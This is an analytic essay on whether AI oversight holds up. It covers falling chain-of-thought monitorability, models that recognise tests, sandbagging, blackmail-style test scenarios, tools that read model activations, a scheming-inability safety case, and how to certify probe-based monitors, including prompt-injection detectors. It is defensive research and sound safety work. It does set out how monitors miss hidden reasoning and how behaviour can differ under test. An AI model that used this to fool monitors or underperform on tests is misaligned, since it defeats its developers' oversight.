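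Model size had a clearer effect on monitorability. OpenAI trained a family of models whose initial training compute spanned two orders of magnitude, then compared them at equal capability. A larger model does more computation for each token it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations and write less of it down. OpenAI found that it could often replace a large model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned at length, and get similar capability with better monitorability. OpenAI calls the extra compute or slight loss of capability this requires a "monitorability tax". The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend.

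### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

A separate OpenAI study from March 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, reported that the company's models were bad at following instructions about how to write their reasoning and became worse at this with more training. This was reassuring at first, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't make it look acceptable to a monitor either.

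GPT-6 Astra reversed the trend six months later. When the chain of thought was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, but Astra's rate was 60.9%. These figures come from OpenAI's system card for Astra, which the critical commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes at length.

OpenAI's standard tests also showed that Astra was less monitorable than earlier models, meaning that its chain of thought revealed less about its misbehaviour. This is partly because Astra solves problems with fewer reasoning tokens, which gives a monitor less to read. In tests that gave Astra a reason to hide misconduct, monitors that saw both its reasoning and its actions still caught most of the misconduct. However, OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming on a test.

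OpenAI attributes the fall to the jump in Astra's intelligence, not to direct pressure on the chain of thought or a change in the model's architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that capability explains much of the fall but argues that something else must have contributed, because the fall is larger than expected from earlier models and is concentrated in tests where the reasoning could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions. Astra also uses a little "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more computation before it writes the next token, but OpenAI believes this has had a minimal effect so far.

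If an architectural change or a mistake in training reduced monitorability, the developer can undo it. But if monitorability falls simply because models become more capable, each new generation will be harder to monitor, and keeping the reasoning readable will require accepting something like the monitorability tax.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested how much Astra can do without writing any reasoning. It estimated that the model can solve maths problems that take a person about 30 minutes. The commentary gives five to nine minutes as the expected figure for a model of Astra's general ability. The institute warned that it had little time for the work and that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the estimate. It couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent.

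OpenAI argues that the danger is limited because Astra doesn't seem able to hide the reasoning for one task inside innocent text about another, so misbehaviour that needs a lot of written reasoning should still be visible. The commentary's objection is that the notes a task requires need not be incriminating. Someone plotting a revolution can keep train times in a notebook that the secret police read, as long as the plot stays out of it. This seems right, so OpenAI's argument applies only to plans whose written steps would look suspicious on their own.

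OpenAI's better defence is that the monitors it uses check actions as well as reasoning. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 warning and now at OpenAI, says that these combined monitors still work reliably. Monitors that checked only actions also did better on Astra than on earlier models. The performance claim can therefore still hold for break-ins, escapes and other conduct that leaves a trace outside the model. It is weaker for conduct such as deliberate underperformance, which monitors may be able to recognise only from the reasoning.

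Falling monitorability also makes the monitors' statistics harder to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes monitoring during training and deployment among its methods, and the Astra system card uses evidence from chains of thought to argue that the model is well aligned. Suppose two models each misbehave in 1,000 of a million tasks, and the monitors catch 90% of the first model's cases but only 60% of the second's. The second model produces 600 flags instead of 900 and looks a third better behaved, though it misbehaves just as often. A developer that reports fewer flags needs to show that its detection rate hasn't fallen.

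The system card says that if future models show similar declines, OpenAI would probably soon be much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that confidence should already be lower. OpenAI is looking into alternatives, including greater use of activations. However, Panfilov and colleagues' deception probes failed on models with unfaithful reasoning, which is where OpenAI would need them most. For now, OpenAI's frontier training runs bypass the probes and go to a reviewer that reads the chain of thought.

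## Release decisions that depend on whether a model knows it is being tested

Much of the evidence a developer uses to decide whether to release a model comes from tests. Testers put the model in staged situations, such as one where it could blackmail an engineer to prevent its own shutdown, and count how often it misbehaves. The release decision is a gate whose signal is the test record, and it works only if the model behaves in tests roughly as it will in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's stated or unstated recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption.

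### Two models with the same test record

Take two models that each misbehave in 2% of tests. Model A misbehaves in 2% of all tasks, whether or not they are tests. Model B never misbehaves when it thinks it is in a test, but otherwise does so 10% of the time. It recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 5% of real tasks for tests. Its rates of misbehaviour are therefore

in tests: 0.20 × 10% = 2%

in use: 0.95 × 10% = 9.5%

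After release, B would misbehave nearly five times as often as A. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal this, because they would only measure the 2% more precisely. The developer needs to know how often B recognises a test and how its behaviour changes when it does.

Developers can check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate of such recognition rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. *AI safety tests have a new problem* (The Decoder) describes experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' reasoning. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose when researchers removed suspicions of being tested and fell when they added them.

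Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic also warns in the report that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that it is more likely to be released. A low score on such a test therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

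### When recognition makes a model look worse

Recognising a test can also make a model's record worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six OpenAI models' behaviour in a safety test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar real situations from anonymised Codex logs. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

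The gap seems to depend on what a model thinks the test is for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material they read. A model looking out for planted instructions has a reason to ignore a warning it finds in that material.

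These figures alone could simply mean that the runs with a correct guess were easier. But Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them that the task was a test made no significant difference, while naming the right objective raised success rates substantially and naming the wrong one lowered them substantially. They acknowledge that the match between tests and real cases is approximate and that six models is a small sample.

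In *SayDo* (2026), a set of tests in which language models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous runs where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But in one run, a model reasoned that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, decided that the test probably required pouring the liquid, and poured it.

A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every good score. OpenAI has started to track the gap directly, but this requires records of real use, which an unreleased model doesn't have. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes a substitute that starts from anonymised conversations with a recent model and simulates how the new one would handle them. Infobae reports that the model may still notice the simulation if the simulated tools return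 inconsistent results. More capable models notice such flaws more easily, so a newer model may recognise a test that seemed realistic to an older one.

### How Natural Language Autoencoders put activations into words

A model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. To look for this, Anthropic developed Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe. An NLA consists of two language models. The "verbaliser" turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, and the "reconstructor" tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, though the reconstructor keeps only its earlier layers. Training repeats these steps:

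1. Run the model under study on some text and record the activation h for one token, usually at a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. Insert h into the verbaliser's prompt, where the vector for a word would normally go, and let the verbaliser write an explanation z.
3. Give z to the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Measure the error as the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖².
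5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for explanations that lead to small errors.

The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

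None of these steps rewards an explanation for being true, or even readable. In some early runs the verbaliser's output degenerated into garbled text while the score went up. The team therefore first trained both parts on summaries of text passages by Claude Opus 4.5, which was asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that this prompt is leading and introduces unknown biases. The explanations also read like reports of thoughts partly because the verbaliser was trained on summaries written that way.

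### Unstated awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one transcript, it declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test. The NLA's explanations of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then graded whether each explanation showed awareness of a test. The team counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its explanations did. Two members of the team graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

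Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never said it was being tested, and stated awareness exceeded 5% only on the blackmail test. For comparison, the same method flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The 5% line is close to this background rate, which comes from only two flags in 50 transcripts. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use. Using more tokens per transcript also produces more false flags. If one explanation in 1,200 wrongly mentioned a test, the method would flag about 4% of transcripts using 50 tokens per transcript, but about 34% using 500.

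In the blackmail test, the NLA found awareness less often than the model's response stated it, which is a more serious problem. One reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But even the explanations for tokens right next to the model's statement showed no awareness. If the method can miss a suspicion that the model has just written down, its failure to find one is weak evidence that the model has no suspicion.

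According to the paper's summary, the audit before Opus 4.6's release found unstated awareness of being tested. However, the summary presents the count across 16 evaluations as a research experiment and says that Anthropic plans to include such checks in future audits. The figures are therefore not evidence that Anthropic based the release on a measurement of awareness.

### Whether the explanations are true of the model

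A high reconstruction score shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the explanation can still be wrong about what the activation does. For example, if the verbaliser wrote "safety evaluation" whenever the model read melodramatic fiction, the reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase into the activation for melodramatic fiction, and the false explanation would score highly.

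Early results from a similar tool fit this argument. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev in which the tool's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes still classified the same activations better.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't compare the explanations with what Claude believes, because nobody can observe that directly. Instead, they changed things that should make the model more or less likely to think it was in a test, and checked whether measured awareness changed to match:

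- They compared tests with real use, and measured awareness was higher in the tests.
- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who wanted to identify a compound they had just made. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.
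- They steered the model by adding a vector to its activations. The vector was the difference between activations for a prompt that mentioned testing and for a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the vector raised measured awareness and subtracting it lowered it.

The team concludes that measured awareness rises and falls with the model's belief that it is being tested, but not that a reading of 20% means a 20% belief. Even the weaker conclusion is open to doubt. Tests and real requests are different texts, so a tool that only described the text could produce the first two results. The grader counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, but a model could recognise a question in the style of GPQA, a well-known set of science questions, without believing that it is being tested. Both flagged Claude Code transcripts were conversations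 about designing evaluations, so the measure can evidently respond to the topic. Steering is a better test because the prompt stays the same, but the steering vector came from a prompt about testing and may have added the topic along with any belief.

Another experiment provides better evidence that explanations can describe something the model uses. The team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanations, converted the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. However, this was a toy problem, and the original behaviour didn't seem to recur when the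 team used Anthropic's public interface. The experiment also tested the model's response to rewards, not its belief that it was in a test.

Many claims in the explanations are false. When the team checked claims about the text the model was reading, general claims were right about 64% of the time and specific ones 24%, according to The Decoder. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable, so the team looks for repeated themes. No one has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model thinks, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

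In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with known answers for NLAs of a small Qwen model. With longer training, the NLAs' explanations revealed less about the method behind a maths answer and when a text was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. Yet the explanations did contain information the model struggled to report. Qwen was usually better at identifying a writer's age group or native language from the explanations than from the writing itself.

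The test most relevant to release decisions was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on it stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

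That would be a severe limitation, because a release decision depends on what the model would have done if it had believed the task was real. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that a model can represent the difference between a test and real use without behaving differently. The well-behaved Model A might recognise every test too, so even a perfect measure of recognition couldn't distinguish it from Model B.

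NLAs have a better record as a source of leads, and an auditor can tolerate many false leads if they can be checked independently. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the explanations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The team then found training examples with translated prompts but untranslated answers. In another exercise, AI agents tried to explain a deliberately misaligned model's behavior. With an NLA but no access to the training data, they succeeded in 12% of runs, while agents with other tools almost never did.

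### Two ways to answer without reading the model

An auditor could also ask an activation oracle whether a model thinks it is being tested. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and answers questions about them. Anthropic describes training one on three kinds of task: answering questions about a model that was given special instructions, such as to act like a pirate; classifying text; and predicting the words just before or after the token an activation came from. On four auditing tasks, such as finding a secret word that a model had learned not to reveal, oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three.

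A paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models and identified two ways they can get answers right without finding out what a model thinks. Much of their training involves predicting nearby text, so they can recover some of that text from the activations and paraphrase it, which the paper calls text inversion. They are also capable language models, so they can sometimes answer from their own knowledge without using the activations. When asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracles answered mostly from their own knowledge.

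The oracles were at or near chance on three tasks in which paraphrasing couldn't help:

- They had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote any of it. They gave the same handful of numbers whatever the problem.
- They had to recognise when a model had changed its answer to please a user and then justified it without mentioning the user. They couldn't reliably distinguish this reasoning from honest reasoning.
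- They had to say what confused a model about a logic puzzle that lacked key information, and couldn't.

Both shortcuts could produce a convincing answer about test awareness. An oracle that recovered "Kyle", "affair" and "shut down" from the activations could correctly infer, as many readers would, that the scene was staged, even if Claude never drew that conclusion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", then swaps the two options to cancel any preference for the one named last. The swap doesn't address either shortcut. The ICML paper recommends also asking each question without the activations, because an answer that stays the same can't have come from them.

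NLAs are less exposed to the problem in one respect, because the verbaliser receives no question that might suggest an answer. But it sometimes copies sentences from the text, and as a capable language model it could also make guesses. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence that it does more than copy. In models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, the explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions, though some of these may be guesses from the hints.

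The ICML paper describes the oracles' limitations as fixable and reports that the oracles did better on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting that someone had altered a model's activations. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, though the oracles became much easier to use.

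### DeepMind's case that Gemini cannot scheme

A developer could avoid reading a model's beliefs by arguing that the model isn't capable of doing serious harm in secret. Google DeepMind argued this in 2025 in a safety case for the internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer doesn't want.

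*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument that Gemini can't cause severe harm by scheming. The first premise is that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. The second is that Gemini lacks at least one of these, and the evidence for this comes from five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and a great advantage of the argument is that it doesn't require proof of Gemini's good intentions.

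The reviewers answered with three "counter-cases", arguments that the conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence. In one, they argue that nine of the 11 awareness tests check much the same thing, whether the model notices that it must change a configuration file to finish a task, and that only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support. The model might also have underperformed on purpose, and DeepMind gives no argument for ruling that out. The reviewers conclude that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini doesn't reliably do the specific things tested, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the underlying abilities.

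They also object that the awareness tests record actions and "cannot measure internal state, reasoning, or understanding". If Gemini leaves the configuration file alone, it may not have understood its situation, or it may have understood and chosen not to act. The case is partly circular here, because test failures are evidence of inability only if the model was trying, and a model with some awareness of its situation might have a reason not to try.

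This objection is sound, but it is less clear how to address it. The reviewers fault DeepMind for not using interpretability methods to examine its model's internal states. NLAs can miss awareness that a model has just stated, and oracles failed when they couldn't take shortcuts, so a negative result from either would have added little. The reviewers also suggest trying harder to draw out hidden abilities, which is more promising because the case depends on what Gemini can do. If Gemini then succeeded at a task it had failed before, that would show that the earlier failures weren't due to inability.

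Better tests would still not satisfy the reviewers, who say that systems capable of severe harm typically need a failure probability of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion tests without a failure, all representative of real use. No developer could do that for any model, so the objection applies to testing in general, not just to Gemini.

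Another counter-case concerns DeepMind's reasoning that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model would need comparable stealth. The reviewers cite CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after 45 minutes of erroneous orders. Both were accidents, so they show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, but not that a schemer would succeed. A model that made such a change on purpose could, however, pass it off as a mistake. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

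The remaining objection is that test results alone can't justify deployment. A developer may update the model after the tests, and a model with access to the testing software could tamper with that software. The reviewers want evidence about how the developer controls changes and who has the authority to stop a release.

DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft. In its paper, it had already acknowledged several of the weaknesses, including deliberate underperformance, evaluation awareness and a small, noisy set of human results for comparison, but maintained that the case would hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues reply that DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deploying Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as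 research.

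## The measurements that would justify a gate

Barrett and colleagues objected that DeepMind's tests supported a narrower conclusion than DeepMind drew. The same objection applies to many claims about probes, and Gao, of Alibaba Cloud, proposes rules for deciding how much a probe's results support. The rules cover performance claims in detail. Internal and absence claims need other tests, which researchers have only begun to develop.

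### An eight-part contract

The first step, which Gao calls an Operational Validity Contract, lists eight things a developer has to specify before a probe's score has a definite meaning. The examples in the table come from Gao's experiment on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tools while an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads.

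| Part | Question it answers | Gao's answer for AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What does the monitor predict? | Whether the agent will carry out the planted instruction |
| Observability | What could a detector without the activations have read by then? | Everything the agent had read, including the planted text |
| Identity | Which cases are too alike to appear in both training and test data? | Those that share a user task |
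| Timing | When does the monitor give its score? | After the agent reads the planted text and before it acts |
| Unit | What counts as one case when an alarm goes off? | One attack scenario, which the agent attempts ten times |
| Comparator | Which rival detector does the monitor have to beat? | A text classifier that also uses forecasts from a larger language model |
| Calibration | Which data and which rule set the threshold? | The highest scores of safe attempts in separate scenarios |
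| Cost | What do the monitor and its alarms cost? | Part of the computing cost; Gao didn't measure the cost of reviews or wrongly blocked work |

Changing any of these changes the claim. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 after the agent has sent the money cannot replace one with an AUROC of 0.80 beforehand.

Once the contract is fixed, the evidence can support a claim at one of three levels:

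1. **Representation accessibility.** A probe that the developer fixed before the test ranks new cases well, so the information is in the activations in a form that a simple classifier can use.
2. **Restricted predictive value.** Adding the activations also improves on a competitive detector that had the same text at the same moment, by more than chance would explain.
3. **Alarm-policy validity.** With a threshold chosen on separate data, the monitor also keeps false alarms within the stated limit on new cases and catches enough of the bad ones. The developer has to decide in advance how many test cases that requires.

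The third level is roughly a performance claim with all its conditions written down. None of the levels is an internal claim. A detector's accuracy also doesn't establish that acting on its alarms helps. Gao cites work by Vasudev and colleagues in which interventions triggered by a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could make agents succeed less often.

### False alarms over a whole task

The choice of unit matters because a monitor may check an agent many times during one task, and each check can be wrong. In Gao's example of ten independent checks on one harmless task, a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 1 − 0.95^10, or 40.1%, chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is 22.6% with five checks and 64.2% with twenty.

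Checks on the same task are rarely independent, since they cover much of the same text. If each of ten checks goes off 5% of the time, the share of tasks on which at least one goes off could be anywhere from 5%, if the checks always agree, to 50%, if no two ever go off on the same task. Collecting more data on single checks doesn't narrow that range.

An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per task, but doesn't know how the ten checks are related, can divide the limit by ten and allow 0.5% per check. This is barely stricter than the 0.51% that independent checks would need. But if the checks mostly agree, it is far stricter than necessary and the operator loses detections. Gao's method avoids guessing how the checks are related. It gives each harmless case the highest score from any of its checks, then sets the threshold using those scores.

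### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

Setting a threshold also requires enough data. Suppose an operator collects m harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. None of the m cases sets off the alarm, but the sample may, by chance, have missed the kind of harmless case that scores higher.

Let α be the highest false-alarm rate the operator will accept. The threshold is too low only if all m cases happened to come from the lower-scoring 1 − α of harmless cases. For independent cases, the chance of that is (1 − α)^m. To be wrong with a probability of at most δ, the operator needs (1 − α)^m ≤ δ, which means

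m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and the smallest whole numbers that satisfy this are:

| False-alarm limit | Independent harmless cases needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This is the arithmetic behind the rule of three, which gave the bound for OpenAI's random sample. A company that screens millions of chats can easily find 2,995 harmless ones, but one that tests agents on long tasks may have to pay for each case. It will probably also need one of the stricter limits, because bad tasks are rare.

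The minimum number of cases is enough to certify a threshold, but that threshold is usually higher than necessary. With 59 cases, the expected false-alarm rate is only 1 in 60, or 1.7%, although the operator was willing to accept 5%. With more cases, the operator can safely lower the threshold. In one of Gao's audits, 372 harmless cases allowed a threshold at the 12th-highest score, where the expected rate is about 3.2%.

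The cases have to be independent, so 300 paraphrases of ten requests don't count as 300 cases. They also have to come from the same distribution as the traffic the gate will handle, and adding more cases can't make up for a mismatch.

### Four audits, none at the top level

Gao applied these rules to four monitoring tasks. In the first, which reuses data from *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, the monitor judges whether a prompt describes a high-stakes situation. In the second, it predicts whether a small Llama model will refuse a request. The third task is AgentDojo. In the fourth, the monitor predicts whether a web-browsing agent will fail at a task in customer-management software. The "5% setting" is a threshold that Gao could certify, with 95% confidence, to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5%.

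| Monitor | AUROC | Bad cases caught at the 5% setting | Actual false-alarm rate | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes prompts (text and activations) | 0.957 | 64% | 0.7% | Restricted predictive value |
| Refusals (text and activations) | 0.935 | 72% | 2.4% | Restricted predictive value |
| AgentDojo (average activations) | 0.922 | 0 of 38 | 0% | Representation accessibility |
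| Web tasks (activations) | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | Representation accessibility |

No monitor reached the top level. The reasons differ, and some of them have little to do with the probes.

The monitor's 64% detection rate, low for an AUROC of 0.957, was measured at a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. Gao had only 69 harmless cases for calibration, so the threshold had to be set at the highest score among them. With more calibration data, the same monitor might well catch more. The strict threshold matters less for refusals. An ordinary 5% threshold, without the certificate, would have raised the activation probe's detection rate only from 71.9% to 74.8%, so most of the missed refusals scored too much like harmless cases.

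Both monitors also failed Gao's requirement to catch at least 80% of bad cases at the 5% and 10% settings. That requirement suits a gate that works alone, but it's too high for a first filter that takes little compute. The first two audits couldn't have reached the top level anyway, because Gao designed them after seeing earlier results and hadn't fixed the number of test cases beforehand.

On AgentDojo, the monitor that caught none of the 38 unsafe cases was a secondary one that averaged activations over the whole prompt. Gao's main activation probe, which used only the last token, had a lower AUROC of 0.80 but caught two of the 38. The text-only detector also caught two. At the 10% setting, the probe caught 20 and the text-only detector 22, but they also raised false alarms on 14 and 15 of the 75 cases with safe attempts. The certificate was mathematically sound, but the new tasks differed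 from the calibration cases. If both had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been under 0.2%.

These figures also depend on the unit counted. Gao counted ten attempts at each scenario as one case. When Gao counted single attempts instead, the monitor that combined text and activations detected between 0% and 96% at the 10% setting, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. An operator therefore can't use the "none of 38" figure to predict what would happen to an agent that tries each task once. The average also doesn't show where false alarms occurred. At the 5% setting, the text-only detector's two false alarms were both on Slack tasks, where its false-alarm rate was 14%, against 2.7% overall.

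The web tasks had too little calibration data for the monitor to detect anything. The agent's test runs produced 2,237 scored moments, but the independent units were task templates, and the calibration data had only 23 harmless ones. A 5% limit needs 59, and a 10% limit needs 29. With so few templates, Gao's rule sets the threshold at infinity, so the monitor never raises an alarm. A report could misleadingly present this as a false-alarm rate of 0%.

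A developer who chooses between probes by AUROC can pick the worse gate. In a further experiment, Gao retrained the refusal probe to concentrate on the strict end of the scale. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught more refusals (81% instead of 78%) with fewer false alarms. Gao found this after inspecting the test results, though, and a similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection much worse.

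This is one author's study. Its two forward-looking tests used a single layer of one small model, and both had fewer test cases than Gao had required in advance. The study shows that a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless as an alarm, but not how often this happens. No monitor passed, so there is no example yet of a successful audit under these rules.

### A fair comparison with text

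The second level requires comparing the probe with a detector that reads only text. Gao argues from information theory that activations add no information to what the model has read, so any advantage a probe has must be practical, such as needing less computing or fewer training examples than a text detector that performs equally well. If a developer reports only the probe's score, nobody can tell whether the activations contributed anything that counting words would have missed.

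The argument has two limits. First, it assumes the text detector sees everything the model saw. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared probes with a classifier that counts words in the prompt. The probes did only slightly better before the model had reasoned about its task, but much better afterwards. The paper concludes that more information about the decision becomes available during reasoning. That is plausible, but the classifier had only the prompt, while the later probes also had the benefit of the reasoning. A fair comparison would give the classifier the reasoning too.

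The second limit is that the argument applies to one fixed model. Whether a model has a hidden objective depends on its training, and the prompt may not contain any information about that. Activations could in principle help an auditor tell two models apart when both read the same text.

Whether an activation probe appears to improve detection can depend on the method it is compared with. In Gao's data on high-stakes prompts, a text detector based on word counts caught 38% of the bad cases at the 5% setting, the activation probe caught 50%, and the two together caught 64%. (Their actual false-alarm rates also differed slightly, from 0.3% to 1%.) In the original study of these data, the attention probe also clearly beat word statistics, but a full language model beat the probes, using about a million times the compute. On AgentDojo, where the text detector used a 14-billion-parameter model,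 the combined monitor caught exactly the same cases as the text detector alone at the 10% setting.

Other comparisons are also mixed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) lists several studies in which probes matched or beat monitors that only read text, including at detecting faked answers to dangerous requests. It also cites work in which access to a model's internals didn't help an AI agent audit the model for misalignment.

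Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes for six open models to detect planted instructions in AgentDojo, along with a word-based filter that read only the latest tool output. They tested both in applications that hadn't appeared in training. When they set thresholds on the new application's own traffic, the filter flagged 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the probe flagged 74%. When they carried thresholds over from the training applications, the filter flagged 38% and the probe 82%. An operator who can recalibrate for each product might therefore prefer the filter, while one who can't has a good reason to use the probe.

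Choosing between a probe and a text detector doesn't require a theory of what the probe detects. Gao found that reading one layer's activations from a 7-billion-parameter model added less than 0.1% to the model's running time. A probe that performs only as well as a text detector can therefore still be the better choice, but equal performance doesn't support a claim about the model's internal state.

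### Taking away the surface cues

A probe that beats a good text detector may still be using some regularity that happens to separate the training examples, and a developer making a claim about the model's internal state has to rule this out. The easiest test is to see how well a classifier does without the model or the wording. Kale and Vishwanath gave a classifier seven numbers, such as how many messages the conversation contained and how long the latest tool output was. It reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test for injection probes, close to the probes' own scores. The usual harmless examples come from other points in the attacked conversations, so position and length are enough to identify most of the attacks.

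A harder test uses harmless cases that share the suspected cue. Kale and Vishwanath built two kinds. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the planted text. A "look-alike" keeps the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. Standard probes at their default threshold flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes in applications that were included in their training data. When Kale and Vishwanath added such cases to the training data, the rates fell to 17% and 11%. The probes still caught nearly all the attacks, even those without the usual formatting.

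In new applications, the better-trained probes again raised few false alarms, but they caught only 58% of plain-text attacks, compared with 95% for the standard probes. When Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold to flag 1% of each new application's ordinary traffic, the standard probes caught 87% of successful attacks and the better-trained ones 74%. The standard probes made the better gate there, despite their worse shortcuts, because the strict threshold was above most clean twins' scores. This result supports the defenders' point. Removing surface cues strengthens the case for an internal claim, but it may or may not improve the alarm.

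A probe with a nearly perfect score can still fail a test with matched controls. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied an agent that reads web pages from screenshots. Their probe separated pages with a malicious banner from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner's words with gibberish of the same length, in the same place and colour, the probe could not reliably tell the two banners apart. The test had only 20 attacked pages, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Li and colleagues therefore claim only that the probe distinguishes clean pages from pages with this kind of attack, not that it detects malicious content or that it ignores content altogether.

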